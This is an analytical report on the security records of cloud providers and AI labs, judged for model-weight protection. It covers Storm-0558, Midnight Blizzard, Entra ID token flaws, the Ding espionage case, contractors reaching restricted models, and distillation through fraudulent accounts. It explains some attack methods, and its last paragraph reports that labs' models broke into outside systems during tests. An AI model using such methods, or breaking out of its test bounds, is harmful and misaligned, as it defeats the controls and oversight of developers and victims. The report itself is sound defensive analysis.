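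Some evidence supports giving weight to how a company responds. In Liu and colleagues' model, measures of how long malicious traffic on a network lasted and how often it came back carried about twice the weight of measures of how much there was. The researchers think this suggests that slow clean-up predicts incidents better than the amount of malicious traffic does. One possible explanation they offer is that people and procedures change more slowly than attackers' methods.

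There is less evidence for outside checks. *STRisk* mentions a study by Ikegami and Kikuchi in which the time between breaches was 10 per cent longer where there was an external audit, which would turn a gap of 12 months into about 13. The audits may not be the cause, because organisations that commission them may be more careful to begin with. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. A favourable report on a repair is therefore stronger evidence if the assessor could have published an unfavourable one.

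### How much weight old incidents keep

One way to account for age is to reduce the weight of each incident at a fixed rate. With a half-life of three years, an incident from 2023 would count half as much as one today, and the December 2009 break-in at Google would count about 2 per cent as much. Years without a known incident have to lose weight at the same rate, or a company could keep getting credit for a quiet decade long after its systems had changed.

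No study here establishes how quickly older evidence should lose weight. Liu and colleagues found that their forecasts held up when they extended the window from one month to as much as a year, partly because poor security management tends to persist. This suggests signs of carelessness remain somewhat informative for at least a year, but it doesn't show whether they still are after five.

Discounting old incidents at a fixed rate is also too crude, because some causes stay relevant longer than others. A single software flaw matters much less once the company has replaced the software. A forgotten account or an unrevoked key is stronger evidence of how the company keeps track of its systems, which may not change until someone reorganises the work. An old incident should therefore regain its full weight if a new one has the same cause. It should lose weight faster than usual if the company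 rebuilt the system involved and outsiders have since tested it.

AI labs change so quickly that their early security records may be of little use in judging them now. A lab that had few staff and one hosting provider in 2022 may now have contractors, dozens of computing contracts and AI agents with access to its code. Its clean record from 2022 dates from a time when it was much easier to protect and, because its models were less valuable, less attractive to thieves.

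## Intrusions and thefts at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft, Google and Amazon have held things worth stealing for much longer than the AI labs, so they have longer track records to examine. Those records include two state-backed intrusions at Microsoft, a Google engineer who copied AI designs while planning a startup in China, and a former Amazon employee who stole from one of the company's customers. None of these thieves is known to have taken model weights, but some used routes that could lead to weights.

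### The stolen signing key

The best-documented case is the 2023 intrusion by Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Most of what is known about it comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

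When someone logs in to Microsoft email, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass that identifies them. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a valid token in another person's name without a password or second factor.

Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but was delayed. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and they stopped entirely in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys, so this one still worked seven years after it was created.

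The key should have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Companies and government departments use a separate identity system with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the active keys for both systems in one place, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The key and this flaw together let Storm-0558 open almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

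The group chose its targets selectively, getting into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, through an alert its security staff had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few of the other victims had. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. By then the intrusion had lasted at least a month. It may have started earlier, because the relevant logs typically went back only 30 days.

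Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took ten days to work out that they were making their own tokens. It then cancelled the key, fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys. Some of the victims it warned thought the messages were spam. The Commerce Department was first told that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they first got access on 6 June. The department could not check this itself because it had not bought the extra logging.

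### Microsoft's account of how it lost the key

In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump (a snapshot of the computer's memory) had wrongly included the key. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable explanation.

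Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November, but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It had earlier described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the original account would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

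The hackers did compromise the engineer's account. He worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes that the hackers had compromised his device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave him a corporate login, and in 2021 the hackers used his access to look for information about Microsoft's identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the theft of the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, and nine months later it had not confirmed any of them.

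The key theft matters for model weights even though the hackers went after email. A signing key is among the most closely guarded things a cloud provider has, and someone copied one of Microsoft's without leaving any trace that Microsoft could find. A developer that says it has seen no sign of weight theft may also have been robbed without knowing it, although weights are much harder to copy unnoticed because they are far larger than a key.

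The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other providers. After Operation Aurora, Google had changed its identity system to record most tokens when it issued them, so that it could recognise forgeries, and had automated key replacement where possible. Amazon's system signs each request separately, so an intruder cannot reuse a stolen pass for a different one. Google linked at least one part of Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, so the two companies may have faced some of the same people and responded differently.

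The comparison favors Google and Amazon, but the Board learned about their controls mostly from the companies themselves and did not investigate either one as it did Microsoft.

### Midnight Blizzard

While the Board was at work, Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft by a much simpler method. Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that the group it calls Midnight Blizzard had got into an old test account in late November 2023 using a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The hackers then used that account's permissions to get into corporate email and read the messages of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments.

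Microsoft discovered this intrusion itself on 12 January, after about seven weeks, and told the public a week later. It handled detection and disclosure better than it had with Storm-0558, but the security failure that let the hackers in was worse. Although the hackers were elite, they got in by spraying passwords, which even a lone amateur can do. Multifactor authentication, which RAND expects even at SL1, should have stopped them from getting in with only a guessed password.

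In January Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the hackers had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, but it did not mention AI systems. Customers and Microsoft staff had emailed each other passwords and similar secrets, which the hackers were trying to use. According to *ED 24-02* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers had also taken correspondence between federal agencies and Microsoft.

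The first statement may have been accurate when Microsoft made it, but an early assurance that intruders did not reach valuable systems covers only what investigators have found so far. At an AI developer, a stolen mailbox could likewise help intruders reach the weights if employees had emailed each other the login details for a storage system.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced a company-wide repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after Storm-0558 and before it knew about Midnight Blizzard. Its April progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), puts the work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to its 2026 effort, though it had far fewer systems to repair.

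Some of Microsoft's work dealt directly with what had gone wrong. According to TechTarget, Microsoft said in its first progress report, in September 2024, that it now stored its signing keys in dedicated secure hardware and replaced them automatically. That should make a key much harder to steal and prevent one from staying in use for seven years. Robert Joyce, a Board member who was the NSA's cybersecurity director during the review, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant work to clear up old systems.

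The programme has moved more slowly on its wider goals. SecurityWeek reported in April 2025 that five of the programme's 28 objectives were near completion and another 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that have reached their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten have not made significant progress after more than two and a half years.

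Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that phishing-resistant login now covers 99.97 per cent of user and device pairs, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. If the figures are right, these are large improvements, but attackers look for the exceptions. If Microsoft had a million such pairs, 300 would still lack the protection, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account to get in. The figures also depend on how complete Microsoft's list of its own systems is, and forgotten systems are the most likely to be missing from it.

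Nobody outside Microsoft is likely to check this as thoroughly as the Board did. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Outsiders now have to judge the repair mostly by Microsoft's own figures and by the flaws that have become public since.

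### Flaws found after the repairs began

The most serious of those flaws was in Entra ID, the identity system that Microsoft's business customers use to control who can log in to what. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found it in July 2025 while preparing a conference talk, as he describes in *One Token to rule them all*. Each organisation has a separate area in Entra ID, called a tenant. The flaw would have let him take control of almost any tenant.

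Microsoft's services sometimes need to act on a user's behalf, for instance when Exchange looks something up in the user directory. To do this, they used an undocumented credential called an Actor token, which lasted 24 hours and could not be revoked sooner. Anyone who held one could impersonate a user by attaching an unsigned statement naming that user.

Mollema requested an Actor token in his own test tenant, then changed the note to name a different tenant. He expected Microsoft's system to reject it, but an old interface to the directory accepted it because it did not properly check which tenant the token came from. He still needed an internal ID number for someone in the target organisation, but Microsoft assigned these in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed one in minutes or hours. The attacker could then have looked up the organisation's top administrators and impersonated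 one of them.

Reading the directory this way would have left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes would usually have left an entry, but it would have looked much like an administrator's normal work. No setting available to customers could have prevented the attack.

Of the incidents and flaws here, this one is probably the most relevant to model weights. A top administrator can grant himself rights over anything the organisation keeps on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If a lab had stored its weights there and relied on Entra ID to control access, an attacker could have given himself permission to read them. He would still have had to get terabytes of data out, and the change in permissions should have appeared in a log. But approval rules and hardware keys for the lab's staff would not have helped if he could enter as an administrator and change the rules.

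Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old interface lacked detailed logs, so abuse might not have appeared in those records. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. It also resembled the flaw Storm-0558 used in 2023. The earlier flaw let a service accept tokens from the wrong identity system, and the 2025 flaw let another service accept them from the wrong customer. Microsoft had therefore fixed the earlier flaw without finding every similar one.

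The next serious flaw in Entra ID was more encouraging in one respect, because a Microsoft engineer found it. Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker run code on the identity service without logging in. Microsoft gave it the maximum severity score, as it had the 2025 flaw. The headline was based on Microsoft's first notice, which marked the flaw as exploited. Microsoft corrected this to "not exploited" the next day, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *Entra IDにCVSS 10.0の脆弱性 認証不要でコード実行の恐れ、必要な対策は？* (2026). Microsoft published the notice even though customers did not need to take any action, a practice the Board had recommended to all cloud providers.

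In November 2026 attackers did exploit a much less dangerous flaw in Entra Connect Health, a service that monitors customers' login systems. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, noticed it on 9 November and fixed it on 19 November. The intruders could read administrators' email addresses and some settings, but not passwords or working keys. They could use this information to write convincing fake messages to the people with the most access.

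Microsoft has not said how many customers the attacks affected, who carried them out or when they began. Infobae's *Microsoft admitió que atacantes accedieron a correos de administradores de empresas* (2026) adds that the exposed data included an expired certificate for an internal system that Microsoft had shut down in late 2024. The certificate was useless, but Microsoft was still storing it nearly two years later. Microsoft had introduced the flaw itself less than two weeks after its July 2026 progress report.

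*Microsofts KI-Framework verteilt Malware* (2026), a German news item, reports that unknown attackers put malware into Microsoft's framework for building AI agents, and that the framework then distributed it to users. The attackers could have compromised a developer that used the framework even if the developer had made no mistake.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In the Google case, the thief was after AI secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors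 that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google's controls did not catch this at the time. He had permission to read the files, he was using an approved laptop, and the PDFs were new documents he had made. The indictment also says that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

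Google became suspicious in December 2023, when it noticed another upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched the records it had kept of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had gone unnoticed for about 19 months. Google was still in a better position than Microsoft was with the signing key, because it could establish what Ding had taken and when.

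A jury convicted the former Google worker on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury reached its unanimous verdict in three hours. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade secrets count up to ten.

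Ding stole insights rather than model weights, and his case shows that egress limits do little to protect insights. If the 2,000 pages were plain text, they would total only a few megabytes, which could leave in about a minute under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. Stricter compartmentalization might have reduced what he could read, but some of the material probably concerned his own work.

The Ding case is evidence that Google's engineering does not make it safe from insiders, but it doesn't necessarily show that Google is less secure than the labs. We know about Ding partly because Google kept records of his activity and went to the FBI. A lab with poorer records might never have discovered a similar theft.

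### The theft of Google's customer contacts

In June 2025 a criminal group got into a database of business contacts that Google kept with Salesforce, a company that hosts customer records. The group specialised in phoning employees while posing as technical support and persuading them to connect a malicious app. Google's security researchers had published a warning about this trick the same month.

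Google announced the theft in August, in an update to that warning. It said the thieves had access for only a short time and took names, contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses, much of it already public. The data was on another company's servers, and nothing Google disclosed suggests that the thieves reached Google's own systems, so the incident is very weak evidence about the security of Gemini's weights. It does show that a company can be good at studying attackers and still not protect every supplier and every employee who answers the phone.

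### Amazon and its customers

The best-known theft from Amazon's cloud was probably not mainly Amazon's fault. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million people from servers that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, and Thompson used it to send a request to an internal AWS service that gives programs temporary login credentials. The credentials let her list and copy the bank's stored files, which was far more access than the firewall needed.

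Capital One found out in July, when a stranger emailed that the data seemed to be on GitHub. It told the public 12 days later, and a US regulator later fined it $80 million. Amazon said that its cloud had worked as designed. Under that design, the mistake was Capital One's responsibility, but the design had also made it easy to exploit. That November, AWS added a more secure version of the credential service that blocks most requests of this kind, but customers had to choose to require it.

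Weights can sit in the same kind of storage as the bank's files. A lab that gave a minor server overly broad permissions could lose them the same way, no matter what Amazon did to keep its own staff out.

Microsoft's cloud customers face similar attacks. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that a group linked to the Chinese state ran a campaign with an AI hacking tool, in which it tried to log in to the tenants of more than 2,250 organisations. Most attempts failed, but some gave the group privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. Microsoft said the attackers had not compromised its own systems or used a flaw in its products.

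Amazon has also had flaws in its own systems. In January 2022 the security company Orca described one in AWS Glue, a service that prepares customers' data for analysis. Orca's researchers had obtained credentials belonging to the service itself. Combined with a mistake in Amazon's internal settings, these could have given them access to any data that other customers had allowed Glue to read. Amazon fixed the flaw and said it had found no use of it by anyone but the researchers in logs going back to the service's launch.

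If that is right, Amazon could rule out past abuse much more confidently than Microsoft could in 2025. The flaw would also have exposed less, because it could not reach the weights of a customer that had never given Glue access to them. Amazon's Nitro design, which keeps its operators out of customers' servers, would not have prevented the exposure, because the customer had given Glue permission to read the data.

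### Which incidents matter most for model weights

The table compares the six intrusions and thefts. It leaves out the flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time undetected | Disclosure delay | What the intruder got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | A customer | At least a month | 3 days to the first notified victim, 25 to the public | Email |
| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft | About seven weeks | One week | Email, then some source code and internal systems |
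| Entra Connect Health | Microsoft | Unknown, at most 109 days | Under two weeks | Administrators' addresses and settings |
| Ding | Google | About 19 months | About two months, until the indictment | Designs of AI hardware and software |
| Google's customer contacts | Google | Short, according to Google | About two months | Business contact details |
| Capital One | A stranger | Nearly four months | 12 days | Bank customers' records |

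The data taken in an incident is a poor guide to the incident's relevance to the security of model weights. Storm-0558 took only email, but it did so by defeating an identity system, and similar systems control access to a lab's storage. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the stolen key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications. Midnight Blizzard matters because it moved from an unimportant account towards important systems. Capital One lost ordinary customer records, but through a mistake that could expose any large file. The theft of Google's contacts and the Entra Connect Health intrusion matter much less, unless the addresses help someone trick an administrator.

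For model weights, the most worrying part of these incidents is how long they went undetected. With an egress limit of 100 gigabytes a day, copying out 2 terabytes takes 20 days. Storm-0558, Midnight Blizzard, Ding and Capital One's intruder all went unnoticed for longer than that. This doesn't show that a theft of weights would have succeeded, because none of them was moving terabytes, and doing so might have set off an alarm sooner. But a developer that takes as long as these companies did to notice an intruder can't rely on an egress limit to give it enough time.

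Microsoft has the worst known record of the three cloud providers. The difference is probably not just luck or size, because the Board found that Microsoft's competitors had controls that it lacked. But Microsoft also runs email for many governments, which gives spies more reason to attack it, and nobody has examined Google or Amazon as closely in public. Even so, these incidents make it hard to treat the three as one group, and Google's response to Aurora is not a reason to trust Microsoft.

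## Intrusions, leaks and misused access at other AI developers

The AI labs have shorter track records than the cloud providers, and nobody has publicly investigated one of them as thoroughly as the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, security researchers and the labs themselves. Most of the labs' known incidents involved something other than model weights, as we would expect if a company built around one main asset protects that asset better. But several exposed research that a rival or a foreign government would also want.

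### OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and, they believed, was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

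If the executives were right about the hacker, someone without a state's resources obtained research insights, so OpenAI probably protected those insights poorly at the time. The public account doesn't cover how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or who noticed it.

OpenAI did not announce the 2023 theft of its design secrets, and it may have had no legal duty to do so. As a result, anyone who looked at its public record in early 2024 would have found no trace of the intrusion and might have counted 2023 as a year without a breach.

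In a June 2024 podcast interview, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and, when it dismissed him in 2024, told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI's stated ground for the dismissal was a leak. He had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, and he said he had checked it for sensitive material first.

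OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined the company. That is hard to reconcile with his account, because the incident he described took place while he was an employee. The newspaper treated the two as the same incident. If they were, someone has the order of events wrong. Otherwise, Aschenbrenner was describing a second incident that OpenAI has not made public.

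### A supplier's breach and a hidden recorder

In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its API customers. The attacker exported those customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and some technical details. OpenAI's own systems were not involved, and the data included no passwords, keys or conversations. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

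OpenAI disclosed the Mixpanel incident much faster than the forum intrusion, but that doesn't show that it had become more open. The Mixpanel data belonged to customers, and whoever had it could have sent them convincing fake messages. In 2023, one reason OpenAI gave for not disclosing the forum intrusion was that no customer data was involved. Its response to another theft of research secrets, one it could easily hide, would be a better test of its openness.

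In the autumn of 2026, a recording device turned up in an OpenAI meeting room used for sensitive discussions. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American news site Vox, describes it as wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. A second recorder was in a bag in another room. The suspect is an OpenAI engineer. OpenAI said it had no indication so far that the employee had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

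The first device, which was there to capture speech, had been in the room for days. A recording of a research meeting could contain several insights of the kind that leak through conversation. OpenAI's assurance about files does not cover what people said in the room.

Lebanon24 also mentions that a group of ethical hackers, who look for flaws in order to report them, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in 72 hours. Staff accounts can hold a lot of company business if employees use ChatGPT for work.

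### Three incidents at Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026, outsiders could read unpublished Anthropic drafts without breaking into its systems. Curry (2026) reports in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* that nearly 3,000 files linked to the company's blog were exposed. One draft described a forthcoming model, Mythos, as Anthropic's most capable yet and warned about its hacking abilities. Anthropic blamed human error in the setup of its publishing system.

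Much of this material was meant for publication, so the direct harm was small, but the leak publicly revealed that Anthropic had an unusually powerful unreleased model.

The next month, contractors used that model without permission, as Anthropic described in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is, people working for data-labelling vendors, which supply the human judgements used in training, used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web reports that only a few contractors were involved and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off.

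Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It found that the contractors had not taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core network. That response time is very good, but Anthropic learned of the problem from someone else, after it had gone undetected for several weeks. That delay is closer to Microsoft's seven weeks with Midnight Blizzard than to the hours one would hope for.

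The commentator thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors were working on a biological weapon, and would worry far more that they had collected answers to train a rival model. Anthropic reviewed the logs, but a contractor with a working key is still well placed to copy a model this way, because the company expects many requests from that source.

Bloomberg had reported a very similar case on 21 April. A group that met in a private online chat to collect information on unreleased models had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's login with details from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI, and worked out where the model was. According to The Next Web, the group did this by guessing the model's web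 address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Fortune (2026) reports that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

These may be two accounts of one case. Both involve contractors, a vendor's systems and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview in April. But the access came through a platform flaw and an API key in one account, and through a contractor's login and a guessed address in the other. If there was one case, the outside tip may well have been a journalist's request for comment. If there were two, people working for Anthropic's suppliers got into its most closely restricted model by two routes in the same month.

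In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded that year by former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into Anthropic's internal network in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws, so this was closer to an invited test than a crime. Haber's *Yapay zekâ devi hacklendi! Personel maaşları ve şirket sırları sızdı* (2026), a Turkish account of a Washington Post story, says Cathedral could see internal chat messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, among other things.

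Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not Claude's source code or customers' conversations with the model. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

This fits Anthropic's account of the divisions within its network. It does not prove that those divisions would have kept an intruder away from the weights, since Cathedral may have stopped once it had enough to report. The monitoring also worked better than it did in April. The way Cathedral got in is less reassuring, because security researchers told reporters that it used no sophisticated AI attack and benefited from poor basic security practices around other companies' software. The intrusion came a few months after most of Anthropic's teams met the criteria of the company's 2026 security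 effort.

The messages also matter more than the word "limited" suggests. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in the Vox report pointed out that staff conversations can reveal how a company works and trains its models, even if nobody gets the weights. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI had found design details in similar staff conversations. Both labs therefore had research discussions on systems that were easier to get into than the ones holding the weights.

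### xAI's exposed keys and its former engineer

In March 2025 GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, warned an xAI employee that a private key was visible in code the employee had put on GitHub. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code was taken down within hours. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key had given access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some apparently tailored to SpaceX and Tesla.

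Another xAI key leaked in July 2025, when an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency published code containing a key that gave access to several dozen of the company's models. The employee took the code down after a warning, but KrebsOnSecurity reported that the key still worked.

A key like this lets someone query a model but does not give them its weights. It could still help a rival study an unreleased model or collect answers to train an imitation. Programmers everywhere leave secrets in code, so the leak itself is little evidence about xAI in particular, but the key also stayed active for nearly two months after a warning, which is more telling. The warning went to one employee, who may never have passed it on, but a company can also scan for its own exposed keys and cancel them automatically.

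xAI's other known incident involves an insider. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop in July, shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI, and had then tried to cover his tracks. By its own account xAI discovered the copying within a month, while Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. One quick discovery isn't much to go on, though. Ding stayed at Google for most of the time he was copying files, and a company has an obvious reason to check the laptop of someone who has just left for a competitor. These are also xAI's allegations in a lawsuit, whereas a jury convicted Ding.

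### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, days after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, researchers at the security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems they could reach from the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems, and anyone who found it could have changed or deleted its contents. DeepSeek closed off public access soon after Wiz contacted it.

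A hobbyist could have done what Wiz did, so this system was below SL1. Wiz did not test what the keys would give an intruder access to, because using them would have gone beyond responsible research. An intruder might or might not have been able to reach the model weights from the database. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it has less to lose from weight theft than OpenAI does, but its users had as much to lose from a breach as any other developer's users.

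### When the weights themselves got out

Model weights have leaked from AI developers at least twice, both times without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files for anyone to download. Meta had sent copies to many people outside the company, so a single dishonest or careless recipient could cause a leak. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies had already spread widely. That July, it chose to publish the weights of the next version.

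In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the copy was genuine and said it carried a watermark.

The *International AI Safety Report* found that no theft of weights had been confirmed by the end of 2025. Neither case contradicts this, because the people who leaked these files, or someone close to them, had received them legitimately. Both cases are now old, and we can learn very little from them about how Meta guards a model it wants to keep to itself. They are now mainly relevant to labs that run their models in many other companies' data centres, although those hosts do not receive the weights as files they can use as they like.

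### Copying a model through its paid interface

Distillation means training a model to imitate another model's answers. It involves no break-in, but developers call it an attack when someone gets around their rules to do it, for example by using false identities or hiding which country the requests come from.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September its figure for this kind of copying was 151 million exchanges. The two figures may not cover comparable periods, and some of the more than ninefold increase may come from Anthropic looking harder. Developers that publish no figure may have been copied just as much without measuring it.

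This is mainly a test of account controls, because an attacker can spread the exchanges across several accounts. In the February cases, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could easily pass for a busy customer's use. Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack, provided the imitation also gets noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology tasks. If each exchange counts as one transcript, 15 such accounts would reach that number.

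Egress limits don't help here, because the servers exist to send answers to customers and would have sent these like any others. If the average answer takes up 4 kilobytes, 151 million of them come to about 600 gigabytes. A lab with excellent protection for its weights could therefore still lose much of a model's value this way, and stopping every fake account would not keep the weights from being stolen.

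Anthropic's main technical defence is to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a widely available model with the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, it also uses a smaller model to shorten the remarks Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, these models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than they would have without the defences, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them.

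Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of them, a distillation case, involved misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model. The same report describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys from those companies' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks. A check on new customers would not catch this, because the account belongs to a real company.

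### Comparing the incidents

The table leaves out copying through the interface and the ethical hackers' work at OpenAI, about which little is public.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time undetected | How the public learned | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal forum, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | The press, about 15 months after staff were told | Discussions of AI designs |
| OpenAI: Mixpanel, 2025 | The supplier | Unknown | OpenAI, 17 days after the supplier noticed | Customers' names and email addresses |
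| OpenAI: recording device, 2026 | Unknown | Days | The press | Possibly talk in a meeting room |
| Anthropic: unpublished drafts, 2026 | Outsiders | Unknown | The press | Plans for new models |
| Anthropic: contractors' API key, 2026 | An outsider | Several weeks | Anthropic, after about four months | Use of a restricted model |
| Anthropic: Cathedral, 2026 | Invited testers and, in part, Anthropic | Less than a day, on Anthropic's account | The press | Staff messages and personnel data |
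| xAI: employee's key, 2025 | Outsiders | Unknown, then active for about two months after a warning | The press | Use of private models |
| xAI: government employee's key, 2025 | Outsiders | Unknown | The press | Use of private models |
| xAI: former engineer, 2025 | xAI | Under a month | xAI's lawsuit | Confidential files, allegedly |
| Meta: LLaMA, 2023 | The public | None | The leak itself | Model weights |
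| DeepSeek: open database, 2025 | Outsiders | Unknown | The researchers | Chats and secret keys |

Several of these incidents involved suppliers or their staff. An attacker took OpenAI's customer data from Mixpanel, contractors reached Mythos Preview through a vendor, and Cathedral exploited software that Anthropic had from other companies. In the Bloomberg case, a breach at one supplier helped someone misuse access at another. Labs also share suppliers, so one weak supplier can expose several labs. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the three developers were using the same vendor when their own models broke into outside systems during tests.

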